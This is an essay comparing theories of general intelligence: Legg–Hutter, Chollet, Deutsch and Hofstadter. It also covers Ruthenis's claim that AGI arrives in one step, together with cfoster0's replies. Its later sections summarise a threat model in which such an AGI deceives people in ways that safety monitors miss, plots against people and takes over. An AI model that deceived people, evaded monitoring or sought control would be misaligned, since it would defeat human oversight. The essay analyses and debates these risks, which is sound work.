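Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, and Hutter proposed a way to measure generality in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn this into a formula:

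Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to actions with observations and rewards. It could be a maze, a card game or a stock market.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward can't exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
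- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments count for most.
- Υ(π), the total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter compare several agents. One that acts at random scores low. So does Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because it can only play chess. If the rules of chess take 1,000 bits to describe, perfect play adds at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to the score, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher than Deep Blue because it gains a little in many simple environments.

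That learner does badly in an environment that rewards it only for switching between "up" and "down", since it doesn't take its own last action into account. An agent that remembers two steps can do well there. Both agents keep resting at the bottom of a playground slide, where resting earns a small reward every turn and climbing earns nothing until the slide down on the next turn. Climbing earns more than five times as much as resting over the two turns, but only an agent that plans two steps ahead will choose it. AIXI has the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter were unsure how high people would score, since human brains largely process information from human senses, and suggested that some machine learning algorithms might not score much lower than people. Eighteen years later, LeCun made much the same point against the head of Legg's company.

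The score varies continuously, and no particular value marks the beginning of general intelligence. An agent could toss a biased coin at the start, and then behave either like AIXI or at random for the rest of its life. By changing the bias, we can give this agent any score between AIXI's and that of an agent that always acts at random.

The Legg–Hutter measure is compatible with the binary view. It averages over many environments, so it would give a continuous scale however minds worked inside. A thermometer also has a continuous scale, and water still freezes at a definite point on it. The measure shows that we can describe generality by degrees, but a sudden change in how a mind works could still cause a small or large change in its score.

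Another problem with the measure is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes it by no more than the length of a translation program, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small. But a difference of even 100 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 10³⁰, which could easily reverse the ranking of two agents. No computer can calculate K exactly either, so building a practical test isn't straightforward, as Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects the preference for simple ones, on which all the weights depend.

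### Intelligence as efficiency

Designers can raise an agent's Legg–Hutter score by building in knowledge. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because a system with unlimited built-in knowledge or practice can become highly skilled at any number of tasks and still be unable to cope with a new one. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what the system started with, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differed from that experience.

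Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and learn to play a new card game equally well, one after 50 hands and the other after 50 million. By Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent, at least for games of that kind, even though both can now play the game to the same standard. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) concludes from his definition that general intelligence is a matter of degree and not a binary property.

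Chollet's definition depends on the range of tasks, and he wanted to compare AI systems with people when both start from similar basic knowledge. His ARC benchmarks do this with abstract puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure a talent for one type of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

Goldfeder and colleagues come close to Chollet's view. They want AI researchers to aim for systems that can learn to exceed people at any task people do, and at useful tasks beyond human reach, and they would measure progress by how quickly a system learns. But they refuse to call this "general". Hassabis doesn't treat universality as sufficient for AGI either. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him as saying in January 2026 that AI systems were "nowhere near" AGI. He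 listed abilities they lacked, including learning from a few examples, continuing to learn, and remembering things for a long time. A month earlier he had called the same kind of system an approximate Turing machine.

These positions are consistent, because a system that could learn a great deal in the limit may still learn very inefficiently. If we made any learner sit idle for all but one step in 10³⁰, it would eventually learn the same things, but a learner capable of learning fewer things could beat it at every task anyone ever set. So Hassabis can be right that the brain's design has an enormous range, and LeCun can be right that people are bad at most conceivable tasks. If some step towards general intelligence transforms what a mind achieves, it has to make learning efficient as well as possible. The theory of universal learners leaves open whether that efficiency comes all at once.

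## Deutsch's argument that people are universal explainers

Solomonoff's learner predicts the next digit from the digits so far, but David Deutsch thinks people come to know things differently. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch (2011) points out that people watched the stars for thousands of years and saw only dots. They could not have worked out that each dot is a white-hot sphere far larger than the Earth just by extending the pattern they saw. Somebody had to guess it, and others then had to criticise and test the guess. Deutsch calls such a claim, about what exists and how it behaves, an explanation. He defines "people" as beings that can create explanations, so aliens or machines could be people too. He argues that all people can create the same range of explanations, and that this range includes every explanation there is.

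He builds up to this through the history of writing, counting and computing, where he keeps finding the same kind of event.

### The jump to universality

Early writing systems used a picture for each word. None had a picture for every word, partly because a scribe who invented a new one had to tell every reader what it meant. Scribes added rules instead. One such rule would let an English writer draw a tree next to a sun to mean "treason". The rule worked for some words that had no picture of their own, but not for many others. If each picture instead stands only for the first sound of the word it depicts, then tent, rock, eagle, zebra and nose spell "treason", and a few dozen pictures can spell every word in the language, including words that nobody has coined yet.

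People improve a system in small steps, usually to solve some local problem, and Deutsch calls it a jump to universality when one of those steps happens to make the system universal in its domain. Movable type brought a similar change to printing. A printer who engraves a plate for each page has to start again for the next page, but a printer with movable type can print any page from the same letters.

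Charles Babbage came close to a much bigger jump. He designed the Difference Engine to calculate tables for navigators and engineers, once somebody had set its cogs for the right function. He later realised that punched cards could set the cogs. His improved design, the Analytical Engine, would also punch new cards for its own use and choose which card to read next, which would let it carry out any computation.

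Deutsch's strangest case is the genetic code, which cells use to turn the information in DNA into proteins. It evolved when all living things were single cells, and then it almost stopped changing. The same code now specifies wings, teeth and human brains. Deutsch suspects that the code made a jump to universality, but he says he doesn't know what it is universal for. It presumably can't specify every possible form of life, because it depends on particular chemicals.

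In several of these cases, little happened for a long time after the change. The genetic code produced only bacteria for well over a billion years. Scribes who had an alphabet often used it only for rare words and foreign names. Movable type made little difference in China in the eleventh century, perhaps because Chinese writing used thousands of characters, but it transformed Europe after Gutenberg reinvented it in the fifteenth. So Deutsch's history is good evidence that a small change can remove a limit, but not that results follow quickly.

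### Roman numerals and ours

Deutsch's clearest example is the change from Roman numerals to ours. The early Roman system had symbols for 1, 5, 10, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000, which we can write as I, V, X, L, C, D and M. A numeral's value was the sum of its symbols, since the rule that makes IV mean four came later. Scribes wrote the largest symbols first and replaced a group of symbols with a single one of the same value whenever they could.

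To add 7 and 8 without counting to fifteen, he writes VII and VIII together as VIIVIII, then puts the larger symbols first to get VVIIIII. Two V's make an X and five I's make a V, so the answer is XV.

This works well up to a few thousand. But M is the largest symbol, so 50,000 is a row of fifty M's and a million is a row of a thousand. To compare two such numbers, the scribe has to count the M's one by one. A new symbol for 10,000 would shorten the million to a hundred symbols, but a billion would still take 100,000. However many symbols the Romans added, they would have had the same trouble with larger numbers.

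In our number system, the value of a digit depends on its position. The 2 in 204 means two hundred, and the 0 keeps it in the hundreds place. A million takes seven digits and a billion takes ten. Multiplying a large number by ten adds only one digit, whereas a scribe using Roman numerals would need ten times as many M's.

Yet a patient enough scribe could write any whole number in Roman numerals, repeating M as often as needed, and add any two of them. Even tally marks are enough for that. Deutsch knows this, and says the Roman system falls short of universality only for arithmetic *without tallying*. He also writes of a "hierarchy of universality", with tallying below counting. Roman numerals and ours have the same repertoire, but ours are far more efficient. Roman numerals were also a useful intermediate stage between tally marks and our numerals, and that stage lasted for centuries.

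Archimedes designed a number system that did have a limited range. He wanted to show that the grains of sand needed to fill the heavens could be given a number, so he invented numerals that went up to about 1 followed by 800 million zeros. He then extended the limit to 1 followed by 80 quadrillion zeros. He could have made the system universal by removing the rule that limited it, and Deutsch finds it puzzling that he didn't. But hardly anyone except a mathematician has ever needed a number that large, so the limit made little practical difference. The Roman scribe struggled with a million even though his system had no limit.

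### Why Deutsch thinks universality has to be digital

Suppose a goatherd records his flock by cutting a piece of string as long as each goat. Each time he copies a string, he may be wrong by a tenth of an inch. If he makes each copy from the last one, the error could be ten inches after a hundred copies, and he can't tell by looking, because any length might be the right one. If he uses only whole inches, he can trim or lengthen each copy to the nearest inch, and the hundredth copy will be as accurate as the first.

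Babbage's machines worked in a similar way. Each wheel had ten allowed positions, and if it drifted slightly, it clicked back into the nearest one. Without such corrections, errors build up and limit how long a computation can run before its result is useless. Deutsch concludes that all jumps to universality happen in digital systems, which have a limited set of separate values. He thinks the need for error correction also explains why languages build their words from a few dozen sounds. A story told in sounds that could vary continuously would change a little with every retelling.

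This is a good argument that a universal system has to correct its errors, but many digital systems aren't universal. Turnstiles are digital, and so are a chimpanzee's genes, yet Deutsch doesn't think chimpanzees can explain anything. He therefore needs another reason to believe that people are universal explainers.

### From brains to explainers

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane suspected that the universe is "queerer than we can suppose". Richard Dawkins has given an evolutionary reason to agree. We can't see the colours of most stars, because our ancestors didn't need to. Evolution shaped our brains as well as our eyes, so we shouldn't expect to understand things very unlike anything our ancestors had to deal with.

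Deutsch accepts this argument for every other species. A bird's wings will work on the next island, where the air is much the same, but not at very high altitude. A monkey needs vitamin C and will die where its food doesn't contain any. People need it too, but they have discovered this and learned how to grow or manufacture it. Deutsch thinks that people could live on the Moon in the same way, and that if some task needed two thumbs on each hand, they could build a robot or a glove that had them. He holds that someone with the right knowledge can make any physical change that the laws of nature allow.

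The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that this might not be enough. A chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory, and there might likewise be "aspects of reality that are beyond the capacity of our brains", which other beings could understand. Deutsch replies that this "cannot be so". His reasons, together with what he says elsewhere about computers, amount to an argument with six steps:

1. Brains are physical objects, and a universal computer can simulate any physical object as accurately as anyone likes.
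2. Human brains are universal computers, apart from their limited speed and memory.
3. People can add speed and memory, so no other mind can have hardware that puts it permanently out of our reach.
4. Everything in nature has an explanation.
5. If people could never understand some part of nature, however much speed and memory they added, that would amount to saying that this part of nature is supernatural.
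6. So people can understand anything that any other being can understand.

Deutsch calls steps 1 to 3 the hardware half of the argument, and they are fairly strong. In *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), he told Naval that he had proved a version of step 1, assuming quantum theory is true. In his interview with Patel, he applied the same reasoning to the idea that love or mathematical insight might need a special part of the brain. Such a part would affect the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial device that worked out the right signals and chemicals could replace it, so someone born without the part could have the device fitted.

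But the hardware half of the argument doesn't distinguish people from apes. In his interview with Patel, Deutsch guessed that an ape could be programmed with a fully human intellect, because its smaller memory would probably be enough. If he is right, apes already have adequate hardware and still can't explain anything, so whatever makes people universal has to be in their software. Only steps 4 to 6 deal with software.

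Step 5 is the weakest. Deutsch defends it by supposing that only superhumans understood some region of reality. We would have no way to choose between stories about that region, so we might as well say that Zeus ruled there. Deutsch thinks this would also undermine our understanding of everything else, because whatever lay in that region would affect the things we believe we understand. We would then understand them only as long as we avoided certain questions. For Deutsch, a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that if we changed its details, it would no longer account for what it is meant to explain. Myths don't meet this standard, because one god will do as well as another.

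This is a good reason not to believe any particular story about such a region, but it doesn't show that no such region exists. Rees's aliens would have a good explanation of it that we couldn't follow. Deutsch accepts that apes are in this position, and their inability to grasp quantum theory doesn't make it supernatural. He could answer that apes explain nothing, whereas people already explain a great deal. But he would then have to show that a being that can explain some things can explain everything, and step 5 doesn't show that.

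Someone who can understand every explanation might still be unable to create every one. Deutsch answers this objection with his view of learning. He told Naval that learning is always a creative act in the mind of the learner, because nobody can put an idea directly into someone else's head. On this view, a student who understands relativity has had to guess his way to it, with help from Einstein's papers. That may well be right, but the papers make the guessing much easier than it was for Einstein.

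### What Deutsch infers about machines

Deutsch draws three conclusions from this. No mind could be superior to ours in kind, though it could be faster or know more. An AGI would be a person, with the same range as other people, and it would arrive in a jump from something much less powerful. Making chatbots more convincing will not lead to an AGI.

His reason for the last of these is that what matters is who created the knowledge in the program's replies. In 2008 a program called Elbot won a contest's prize for the most humanlike conversation. A judge typed "I spose it is a little harsh", and Elbot answered with a joke about robot marriages. Deutsch guesses that the program mistook "spose" for "spouse" and produced a joke its programmer had written. If the program had made up the joke itself, the same words would have been evidence of thought. He compares stock replies to a muscle that grows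 with exercise, which looks like a new adaptation but depends on genes that were already there.

When Deutsch published this, he thought chatbots were no better at seeming to think than Eliza, a 1960s program that turned people's statements into questions. Some of his followers apply the same argument to large language models. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* argues that they only "remix" their training data. But Deutsch had expected conversation to expose chatbots, because stock replies become exponentially less likely to pass for thought as a conversation goes on. Language models can hold long conversations on almost any subject. He also wrote that a program that isn't an AI can't ultimately fake being one. Anyone who still believes that has to find where the models' conversation stops passing for thought, or accept that the models are thinking.

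Deutsch is more cautious about machines than many summaries suggest. He writes, "My guess is that every AI is a person." He grants that there could conceivably be levels of universality between an AI and a universal explainer, and perhaps separate levels for consciousness and other attributes. But he "tentatively" assumes that none of these attributes can exist without the others, because they all seem to have arrived together in humans and he knows of no plausible argument for separating them. He also told Naval that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it, and nobody has one. But he includes no such caveat in his reply to Rees.

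### Hofstadter's universal symbols

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reached a similar view in a different way in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007). He thinks of the brain as full of symbols, his term for structures that become active when a person sees or thinks of something. The same structure becomes active, for example, whether a person is looking at the Eiffel Tower or remembering it. As Numéro Cinq (2010) explains, Hofstadter holds that people can represent virtually anything in this way, and he compares this to the universality of Turing's machine. He calls this ability "representational universality". According to Physics Today's *I Am a Strange Loop*, he sees it as the essential difference between people and animals. A person's symbols can even represent their own activity, and Hofstadter thinks this loop produces the sense of being an "I".

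Yet Hofstadter also believes that souls come in different sizes. He uses "soul" in a non-religious sense, to mean the degree to which there is someone inside. Scientific American's *A New Journey into Hofstadter's Mind* describes his playful unit of soul size, the huneker. A mosquito has a tiny fraction of one, an average person has 100, and Gandhi might have had 200.

Deutsch reviewed the book for Physics World in *Going loopy over consciousness*. He agreed about universality but thought the sliding scale was a mistake, since animals are "not miniature people". He also doubted that self-reference was central, because most of his conscious thoughts aren't about himself. Although a universal mind can think about itself, self-reference alone doesn't make a system universal.

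Hofstadter's position is at least consistent, because the ability to form a symbol for anything could be all or nothing while consciousness varies by degrees. But the ability to represent something is much weaker than the ability to explain it. For example, physicists have had a symbol for dark matter for decades and still don't know what it is.

### Finite memory and borrowed understanding

One objection to Deutsch is that a universal machine needs unlimited memory and a brain has a fixed amount. He answers that people have been adding memory for centuries, and quotes Einstein's remark that "My pencil and I are more clever than I." Deutsch needs "infinite" to mean only that there is no point at which people must stop. Patel pointed out that we might only ever be able to reach a finite amount of matter. Deutsch replied that theories of cosmology change about every ten years, and that in any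 case a limit set by the universe isn't a limit set by our brains. The second point seems right, since Rees's aliens would run into the same limit.

But paper is only a partial substitute for a larger brain. A person can store a million facts in a library, but may need to hold more of them in mind at once than a human brain can. Deutsch would have to say that people could enlarge their brains, which nobody yet knows how to do. So his thesis may be true only of people with technology that nobody has built yet.

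A person can also follow every step of a calculation without understanding it, like Turing's clerk with the weather forecast. If aliens gave us a program that simulated one of their scientists, we could run it and still might not understand what the scientist understood. Deutsch recognises the difference, noting that a doctor who asks a patient to consent to an operation has to check that the patient isn't just repeating words.

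Deutsch could reply that we could build the alien program into our own brains, like the device for someone who can't feel love. But we could improve an ape in the same way, and he doesn't call apes universal explainers, so being open to such improvements can't be enough. The difference must be that people can invent the improvement themselves, while an ape needs someone else to do it. That difference is real, but it only helps his argument if people can notice that they are missing something, as people who didn't know about vitamin C could at least see that sailors were dying.

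### Running programs and creating explanations

A universal computer can run any program it is given, but no theorem about Turing machines shows that such a system can also come up with something new, as an explainer must. Some of Deutsch's admirers overlook this. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* asserts that the universality of people "falls out of the Church-Turing Thesis", the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything computable. Deutsch himself doesn't make this mistake. He holds that "if you can't program it, you haven't understood it", and he thinks nobody understands creativity well enough to program it. This is why he thinks no laptop can think, even though every laptop is universal in Turing's sense.

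By that test, nobody understands the ability that Deutsch says is universal, so he is claiming that it has no limits before anyone knows how it works.

Putnam's argument from learning theory also applies to human inquiry as a whole if that inquiry is a computable process. In that case, there is a computable sequence that people would never learn to predict from its digits alone. The recipe for that sequence would be an explanation that people could easily understand if someone told them, but would never arrive at by themselves.

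Deutsch has a partial answer. When he discussed undecidable problems with Patel, he said that even if the laws of physics included a function that nobody could evaluate, physicists could name it and study its properties. They would be unable to make some predictions, but they would still understand the law. This protects his claim that people can *understand* everything, but not the claim that they can *create* every explanation. He could fairly add that Putnam's sequence is contrived and unlikely to occur in nature.

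### Could there be a limited explainer?

Deutsch's opponents can ask why a mind couldn't explain some things and not others. There seems to be no contradiction in a mind that is good at explaining illness, weather and other people's motives but could never understand quantum theory.

Deutsch's best reply is that people can jump between distant ideas, whereas evolution has to improve things in small steps, each of which must leave a living organism. This is why no species has evolved a defence against asteroids, which strike too rarely for evolution to respond. An engineer can imagine a very different tailplane and reject it without building the bad aeroplanes in between. When Naval asked whether this ability was a result of being universal, Deutsch said that it was what the word means, that we "can get to any idea" and then criticise it. If a mind can jump from one idea to a distant one,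 a boundary that it could never cross would look as arbitrary as the cap that Archimedes put on his numerals.

But not every boundary is arbitrary. The programming language with bounded loops can't run its own interpreter, and that limit follows from the same feature that makes all its programs stop. Some feature that makes human thought quick or reliable might limit it in a similar way. The language can also be used for tasks as different as sorting names and forecasting the weather, so being able to move directly between very different tasks doesn't imply being able to do every task.

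Deutsch's examples don't rule out limited explainers either. Before each jump to universality, there was a system that worked over a limited range. Roman numerals were good enough for wages, taxes and interest, and a mind that could explain only a limited range of things might similarly do quite well.

Patel also thinks the evidence is against Deutsch. In *Contra David Deutsch on AI* (2022), he argued that the hypothesis "cannot explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid". Two weeks later he put both points to Deutsch, who attributed clever behaviour in animals to sophisticated programs in their genes, and most differences between people to culture and to what they want to learn. Deutsch therefore does offer explanations, whether or not they fit the evidence.

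### Truths that may be closed to us

Several philosophers and scientists have argued that some truths are permanently beyond human understanding. Colin McGinn called this "cognitive closure". A mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that theory. In 1989 he argued that people are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. We learn about consciousness by looking inward and about brains by observing them from outside, and he thought that neither method could give us the concept that links the two. He didn't think the link was magical, and he thought another kind of mind might find it obvious.

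Jerry Fodor argued more generally in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that every mind has a particular structure, and that a structure that suits it to some ideas is likely to leave it unable to grasp others. He saw no reason for people to be an exception. Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which we may be able to solve, from mysteries, which we can't. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one that requires it to turn at every prime-numbered junction, however long it practises. Chomsky thinks that children learn languages so quickly because their minds are already prepared for languages of a certain kind. He thinks our ability to do science probably has built-in strengths and limits too.

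Deutsch objects that such claims are too easy to make. He told Patel that anyone who says something is impossible needs to explain why. Mathematicians can do this for undecidable propositions because they have proofs. Without such an explanation, he thinks we could say the same of anything, even of the idea that a robot reciting a script had just replaced Patel. Hofstadter had written that "Our very nature is such as to prevent us from understanding our nature", and Deutsch replied in a Physics World review that this held only within Hofstadter's own philosophy.

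McGinn does give a reason, so Deutsch needs a better answer, and he has one in his account of science. If people could form only the concepts observation gave them, they would still think stars were dots. Instead, they guessed at atoms, genes and curved space, then used observation to choose between guesses. McGinn would have to show that people can't even guess the missing concept, which is much harder than showing that they can't observe it.

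Chomsky and Fodor have a stronger argument, because every learner does need built-in assumptions. But an assumption can make an idea unlikely without making it impossible. Solomonoff's learner gives a long program a very small weight, but it will still adopt that program if the data keep ruling out the shorter ones. It can't reach a hypothesis that it never considers. So the existence of innate assumptions shows only that people will be slow to find some ideas. To show closure, someone would have to find a hypothesis that people can't consider, but anyone who understood a description of it would already be considering it.

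### Whether the thesis can be tested

When Patel asked what could falsify the theory that all interesting problems are soluble, Deutsch said that it was a philosophical theory and "could not be proved wrong by experiment". He didn't mention universal explainers by name, but the claim that people are universal explainers is closely linked to that theory and just as hard to refute. If people fail to understand something for a thousand years, Deutsch can say that they still lack the right idea or enough memory. *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch's Framework and Brett Hall's Defense* accuses Hall, who has spent years explaining Deutsch's work to the public, of retreating to unfalsifiable claims in this way.

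Deutsch doesn't regard this as a fatal weakness, since people can still criticise a philosophical theory by argument. That is fair, and the opposite theory is no easier to test, because a believer in cognitive closure can answer every new discovery by saying that the limit lies further out. Past successes are some evidence for Deutsch's view. Brains that evolved for life in Africa can handle quantum theory, which is more than Dawkins's argument would lead us to expect. But past successes can't establish that there is no limit, just as a finite list of tests can't show that a laptop's design is universal.

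Some results would still make the thesis much less plausible. Suppose aliens or machines used a theory to make accurate predictions and build working technology, and were willing to teach it to us. If generations of able students made no progress on even its simplest parts, despite having every memory aid anyone could devise, it would be hard to keep blaming a lack of time.

Deutsch's claims about machines are easier to test, and he has proposed one experiment. He doubts that evolution in a computer has ever created knowledge, because programmers put so much of their own knowledge into the set-up. He suggests taking a robot that can already walk, replacing its program with random numbers, and letting a simulation mutate them and keep whatever works best. He writes that if the robot ever walks better than it did originally, he is mistaken. He has since agreed with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI,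 that an AI would convince him it was a person's equal if it worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could tell the story of how and why it had done so.

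## The argument that AI will become general in a single step

Deutsch expects an AGI to arrive in a jump and then to think within the same range as people. Some writers on AI safety also expect a jump, but they fear it could kill everyone. Thane Ruthenis (2023) explained their reasoning most fully in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. In this "least forgiving" view, developers will get only one try at aligning an AGI (making its goals match what they intend), because lessons from weaker systems won't carry over.

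Ruthenis traces this pessimism to a single belief, that a system either is an AGI or isn't, "with nothing in-between". He thinks it separates a few well-known pessimists from most AI researchers, though he warns that they might not describe it as he does. One of these pessimists is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for more than twenty years.

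### From Turing machines to planning

Ruthenis's argument has five steps:

1. Some important abilities are all or nothing. A system either is Turing-complete or isn't.
2. Some abilities can take only one form. Anything that reasons correctly about uncertainty has to follow the rules of probability.
3. People can model any mathematical object. If mathematics can describe everything in the world, people can understand any system and solve problems in any environment.
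4. A mind in a world much larger than itself needs this ability, because it can't know in advance what sort of model it will need next.
5. General intelligence is a planning procedure that can use any model the mind builds. It is all or nothing because the ability to build any model is all or nothing.

Turing-completeness and probability theory are only analogies here, and probability theory is a poor one because a reasoner can depart from its rules by a little or a lot. Mathematicians have shown that a short list of reasonable requirements leaves only one set of rules for handling uncertainty. Ruthenis adds that a system that departs from those requirements malfunctions badly, but how badly depends on how far it departs. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance, and so pays 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. Exactly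 one ticket pays out, so she spends £1.10 and gets back £1. If her figures were 60% and 41%, she would lose only a penny.

The claim that people can model anything relies on their ability to group things together. A chess player thinks of a strategy instead of a long series of moves, and an economist thinks of a market instead of many individual traders. A group often follows different rules from its parts, as a ball does from its particles, and people master those rules too. If a system is too big to hold in mind, they can use pen and paper. This last step has the same problem as Deutsch's argument, because someone can work through a model on paper without understanding it.

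Ruthenis also thinks that any capable agent would need this ability. A mind is part of the world and can't hold a complete model of it, so the agent has to simplify, and models that work for chemistry are no use for geopolitics. But a crow lives in the same world and gets by with far fewer kinds of model. An agent needs more kinds as it moves into more kinds of environment, so the need is a matter of degree.

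Ruthenis spelled out the last step in reply to a comment. A universal mind must be able to model any new environment, and it also needs a planner that can use the model straight away. He imagines someone who has completely forgotten noughts and crosses. She reads the rules, thinks for an hour, and then plays a machine that moves at random. She will probably win easily. She could practise in her head, but Ruthenis thinks analysing the rules matters more. The centre square lies on four of the eight winning lines, a corner on three and an edge square on two, so she can see that the centre is worth taking before she has played a game. By contrast, he argues, an animal that finds a new fruit learns what it is and whether to eat it at the same time, by tasting it.

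Ruthenis concludes that general intelligence is all or nothing because it requires Turing-completeness, which is all or nothing. This doesn't follow, because something can vary in degree even if it has an all-or-nothing requirement. For example, people need a passport to travel abroad, but some passport holders travel far more than others. A planner can also be partly general. It might handle every game in which the players see the whole board, but fail when some cards are face down. If Ruthenis defined general intelligence as a planner with no such gaps, it would be all or nothing by definition. But a planner with a few gaps might be almost as useful, like the programming language with bounded loops.

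### Concepts built on concepts

Ruthenis expects a jump because crossing the line would change how a system improves. Below the line, a system's rules of thumb need correction from outside. A neural network, for example, improves in training because an algorithm scores its output and adjusts its connections. A system above the line could form a new concept, plan with it at once, and use it to form further concepts, all without outside correction. Its progress would then come mainly from its own thinking, and each advance would help with the next.

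J. S. Hall raised a similar possibility when he asked whether learning machines have a level at which "a program can improve itself without limit". He called this level "universality", though it is a different property from Turing's.

Errors build up along a long chain of concepts, as they do for Deutsch's goatherd. If each new concept has a 99% chance of being sound, a chain of a hundred has only a 37% chance of being sound throughout. At 99.9%, the chance is 90%. A system that works without outside correction therefore has to be very good at catching its own mistakes. In mathematics it can check a proof by itself, but in physics or medicine it usually has to run an experiment. So a system might become self-sustaining in mathematics long before it did in biology, and it would then become general one field at a time.

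Ruthenis compares the jump to grokking, which happens when a neural network does badly on new examples for a long time in training and then suddenly does well. He thinks training builds the necessary machinery bit by bit, but the machinery is of little use until the last piece is in place. Someone who measured only the network's performance would miss the build-up. In his view, an AGI would be the most extreme case of this pattern.

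If Ruthenis is right, many safety methods will fail when they matter most. Researchers might monitor the parts of a network that are active when it deceives someone, but a system that can invent new ways of thinking could deceive people in a way the monitor doesn't cover. Developers also couldn't remove the dangerous abilities and keep the useful ones, because he thinks inventing a new field of mathematics takes the same machinery as plotting against people. He therefore rules out a safe AI assistant that does original research on alignment. In his view, any assistant that could find something new would be an AGI and a threat to everyone.

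This commits him to a testable prediction. If AI systems make important discoveries for years and still can't cope with unfamiliar situations in general, he is wrong about what original research requires.

### An AGI that looks ordinary

Ruthenis accepts that an AGI might not be superhuman at first. Modern humans spent thousands of years hunting and gathering before they built cities. Likewise, the general part of an AI system might start out with little computing power. The system might seldom use that part, or use it badly, and older habits might override it, as fear can override a person's better judgement. Such a system, which Ruthenis calls a "weak" AGI, would have general intelligence, but its behaviour would still come mostly from specialised skills.

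This sounds like good news, because developers could study a weak AGI while it was still fairly harmless. Ruthenis gives three reasons to doubt that they would learn much:

- Most of what they learned would be about the specialised skills. A safety method could ignore the general part completely and still work well, until the general part took over.
- The weak stage might be extremely short. AI companies already train systems with enormous amounts of computing power, so a general part that formed in one of them could become very strong within a few steps of the same training run.
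- Developers might not notice that they had a weak AGI.

It is hard to see how anyone would notice that an AI had become general. A system that learns a new board game may only be blending strategies from similar games in its training data. Ruthenis thinks inventing a new field of science would show that a system is general, but he expects only a dangerously superhuman AI to manage that. In 2023 he believed that language models were not yet general, but admitted that he couldn't be sure.

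So the theory is compatible with a sudden leap, and also with slow improvement, since the AI may be below the line or only just above it. It mainly excludes a long period in which an AI is general but too weak to take over, because Ruthenis allows only "a small margin of capability" for this. If researchers found a general planning component inside an AI system, and the system then kept improving at an ordinary pace for many years, that would count heavily against him. He acknowledges that they would need much better tools for examining networks than they had when he wrote.

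### A world without a line

In the comments under the post, cfoster0 asked Ruthenis what he would expect to see if there were no sharp line. Ruthenis replied that the abilities of animals would vary much more, people would be worse at applying what they know to new problems, and the world would be harder to understand. We might see octopuses benefit from a series of actions and have no hope of ever working out why it helped. But he said people always seem able to work out what an animal is doing and how it succeeds.

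cfoster0 replied that animals and the rest of nature *did* start out incomprehensible to people. Understanding came slowly, as language let people combine their observations and pass them on, and as they built better instruments. No change in the design of the brain was necessary.

Ruthenis's test is also as hard to apply as any test of Deutsch's thesis, because something we can never understand looks the same as something we don't understand yet. For example, biologists still disagree about how migrating birds sense the Earth's magnetic field, but nobody takes this as a sign that humans could never understand it.

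### Whether computers have already crossed it

Even very simple systems such as Rule 110 are Turing-complete, and there is no higher threshold to cross. cfoster0 suggested that minds may be similar, and that the simple neural networks of 1995 might already have passed the threshold for generality. If so, researchers have been studying systems past that threshold for decades, and they can keep applying what they learn from one system to the next.

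Ruthenis answered that if a simple, general method could solve all sorts of problems, programmers would have found it by now and be using it for everything from calculators to image recognition. The early AI researchers, who wrote rules for reasoning by hand, would also have succeeded. He thinks the general method is useful only to a system that already has a detailed model of the world and many rules of thumb, which the networks of 1995 lacked.

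cfoster0 had meant something else. General methods do exist, and they are simple, but they are so slow that nobody has much use for them. And the early approach didn't entirely fail, since it led to programming languages, route planners and software that checks proofs. People just stopped calling these things AI.

cfoster0 then asked where the sharp line was supposed to be, and distinguished three places to look. The first is the design of the machine. There is a sharp line here, between machines that can run any program and machines that can't, but computers crossed it long ago and animal brains probably did too. The learning method is another possibility, but the general methods that anyone knows of are inefficient, and cfoster0 saw no sign that people use a special one that other animals lack. The remaining candidate is the content, meaning the concepts and skills that a mind has learned.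 cfoster0 thought that content made the great difference between people and other animals, and content builds up gradually.

Ruthenis chose the machine's design, by which he meant a universal modeller joined to a universal planner. cfoster0 pointed out that Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, already fits this description. Programmers have built approximations of AIXI, but these haven't produced a leap in performance. Other changes to AI systems have helped far more.

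Ruthenis replied that general intelligence is the procedure that comes up with those other changes. cfoster0 agreed that some strategies, such as trial and error or the scientific method, apply almost everywhere. But in cfoster0's view, they are so abstract that they account for little of the progress by themselves, and most of it comes from detailed knowledge that people gather while using them.

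AIXI is a serious problem for Ruthenis's argument. If a planner only had to be able to use any model, AIXI would qualify, and the line between general and non-general intelligence would be of no practical interest. Ruthenis also needs the planner to work quickly, and he does write that general intelligence finds good rules for a new environment "without needing a lot of trial-and-error". But speed and the amount of trial-and-error are matters of degree. One planner might need a thousand attempts at a new game, another fifty and another two, with no obvious place to draw a line. His argument is therefore all-or-nothing only about the range of models a planner can use, while general intelligence is powerful because of its efficiency.

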